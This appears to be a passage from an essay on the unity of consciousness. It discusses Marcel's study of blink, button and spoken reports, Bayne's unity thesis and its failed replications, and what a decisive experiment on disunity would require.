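In the later blocks, people blinked "yes" on 77.5 per cent of the trials with a light but said "yes" on only 57.5 per cent. So on at least a fifth of those trials, they blinked "yes" without saying it. Marcel writes that people didn't spontaneously notice these contradictions unless they could take their time answering.

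When people guessed, they detected the light on 80 to 87.5 per cent of trials, and the three kinds of answer differed less. Marcel concludes that the reporting blocks measured awareness, while people could also use unconscious information when they guessed. But the guessing blocks came last, and people had been improving with practice, which may explain some of the difference.

Marcel proposes, as speculation, that people's awareness of their own experience is divided. One "reporter" would control the button and another the voice, and they would have different access to the same visual experience. The person would seem to be a single observer while containing several.

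Bayne is more cautious in *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, another chapter of his 2010 book. He thinks we have less reason to treat an answer as evidence of what the *person* experienced if they can give it in one way but not in others. For comparison, he cites a 1980 study of three patients with blindsight who, after practice, could detect lights by blinking or pressing a key while their spoken answers stayed at chance. He tentatively suggests that the light may have triggered the blink before the other responses.

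An even simpler possibility is that the systems controlling the eyelids, the hand and the voice each make a separate, error-prone decision about a weak signal, and therefore often disagree. People said "yes" on 30 to 42.5 per cent of the trials with no light, so many of their answers must have been guesses. Marcel found the same differences when people gave only one kind of answer throughout a block. He takes this to show that answering in three ways at once didn't cause the conflict, but it also fits the idea that some ways of answering are more accurate than others.

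Marcel's result is not secure. Hulme, Roulston and Overgaard (2023), in *Does report modality modulate psychophysical sensitivity?*, note that Marcel reported no statistical tests and that they couldn't reconstruct any from the published figures. They give his results as sensitivity scores, where zero means no ability to detect the light. Blinks scored 0.91, button presses 0.85 and speech 0.18, so nearly all of the difference is between speech and the other two.

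Hulme and colleagues tested nine people, who reported a briefly flashed disc with eye movements in some blocks and key presses in others. Their data were about twice as likely if the two methods were equally sensitive as if they weren't, which is too weak to settle the question. They also reanalysed the only earlier attempt they knew of to repeat Marcel's finding, which tested ten people, and it was inconclusive too. They estimated that if the methods don't differ, a study would need 78 people on average to produce strong evidence of that.

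Both comparisons were between eyes and hands, where Marcel had found little difference. Neither tested speech. In Hulme and colleagues' own experiment, people gave only one answer per trial, so the experiment couldn't have produced the contradictions that made Marcel's result interesting.

### What a clear case would look like

Suppose a volunteer with an intact brain sees two coloured dots, one on each side of a screen, for half a second. Both are easy to see. She can name the colour on the left and press a key for the colour on the right, quickly and confidently. But she can't tell whether the two colours match, however she responds. When asked, she says she saw both dots at once and nothing seemed odd.

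The dots have to be easy to see because two experiences can't be disunified unless both occur, and it is unclear whether both did with Marcel's faint light. Using only two dots rules out the bottleneck explanation, since people can ordinarily report far more than two colours together. Both experiences should also be of the same kind. Bayne thinks consciousness may be partly "federal", meaning that different kinds of experience feed different systems of control. Pain, for example, might mainly drive people to avoid injury. If so, failing to use a pain and a smell together would be weak evidence that they weren't experienced together.

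The experimenter would also have to ensure that the way the volunteer answered didn't change what she experienced. When people must respond quickly to lights and sounds, they often miss a sound that comes with a light, though they easily detect the sound alone. In a 1989 study, a patient with neglect seemed unaware of the left half of a line when marking its midpoint with the right hand, but not when using the left. If preparing to speak made the volunteer miss the right-hand dot, and preparing to press the key made her miss the left one, she would never experience both dots on the same trial. As a precaution, the experimenter could wait until the dots had disappeared before telling her whether to speak or press the key.

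Finally, patients must not be able to pass the test by clever guessing. In 1990, Justine Sergent reported that three split-brain patients couldn't tell whether digits on opposite sides were the same, yet could easily say which was larger. Hurley used this result to raise the possibility of partial unity. Marcel reports that Sandra Seymour and colleagues could not repeat it with two other patients, and that they showed how a patient could succeed after seeing only one digit. The patient could say that the other digit is larger after seeing a 4 or less, and smaller after seeing a 6 or more. With two different digits from 1 to 9, this is right 78 per cent of the time. When Seymour's group chose digits that made the strategy useless, patients' scores fell to chance.

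Even if a volunteer passed all these checks, that would not prove disunity, because Bayne allows that phenomenal unity can survive even a severe failure of access. But he accepts that anyone who claims unity survived in a particular case has to explain why access failed, and it's hard to think of an explanation when there are only two dots and the brain is undamaged.
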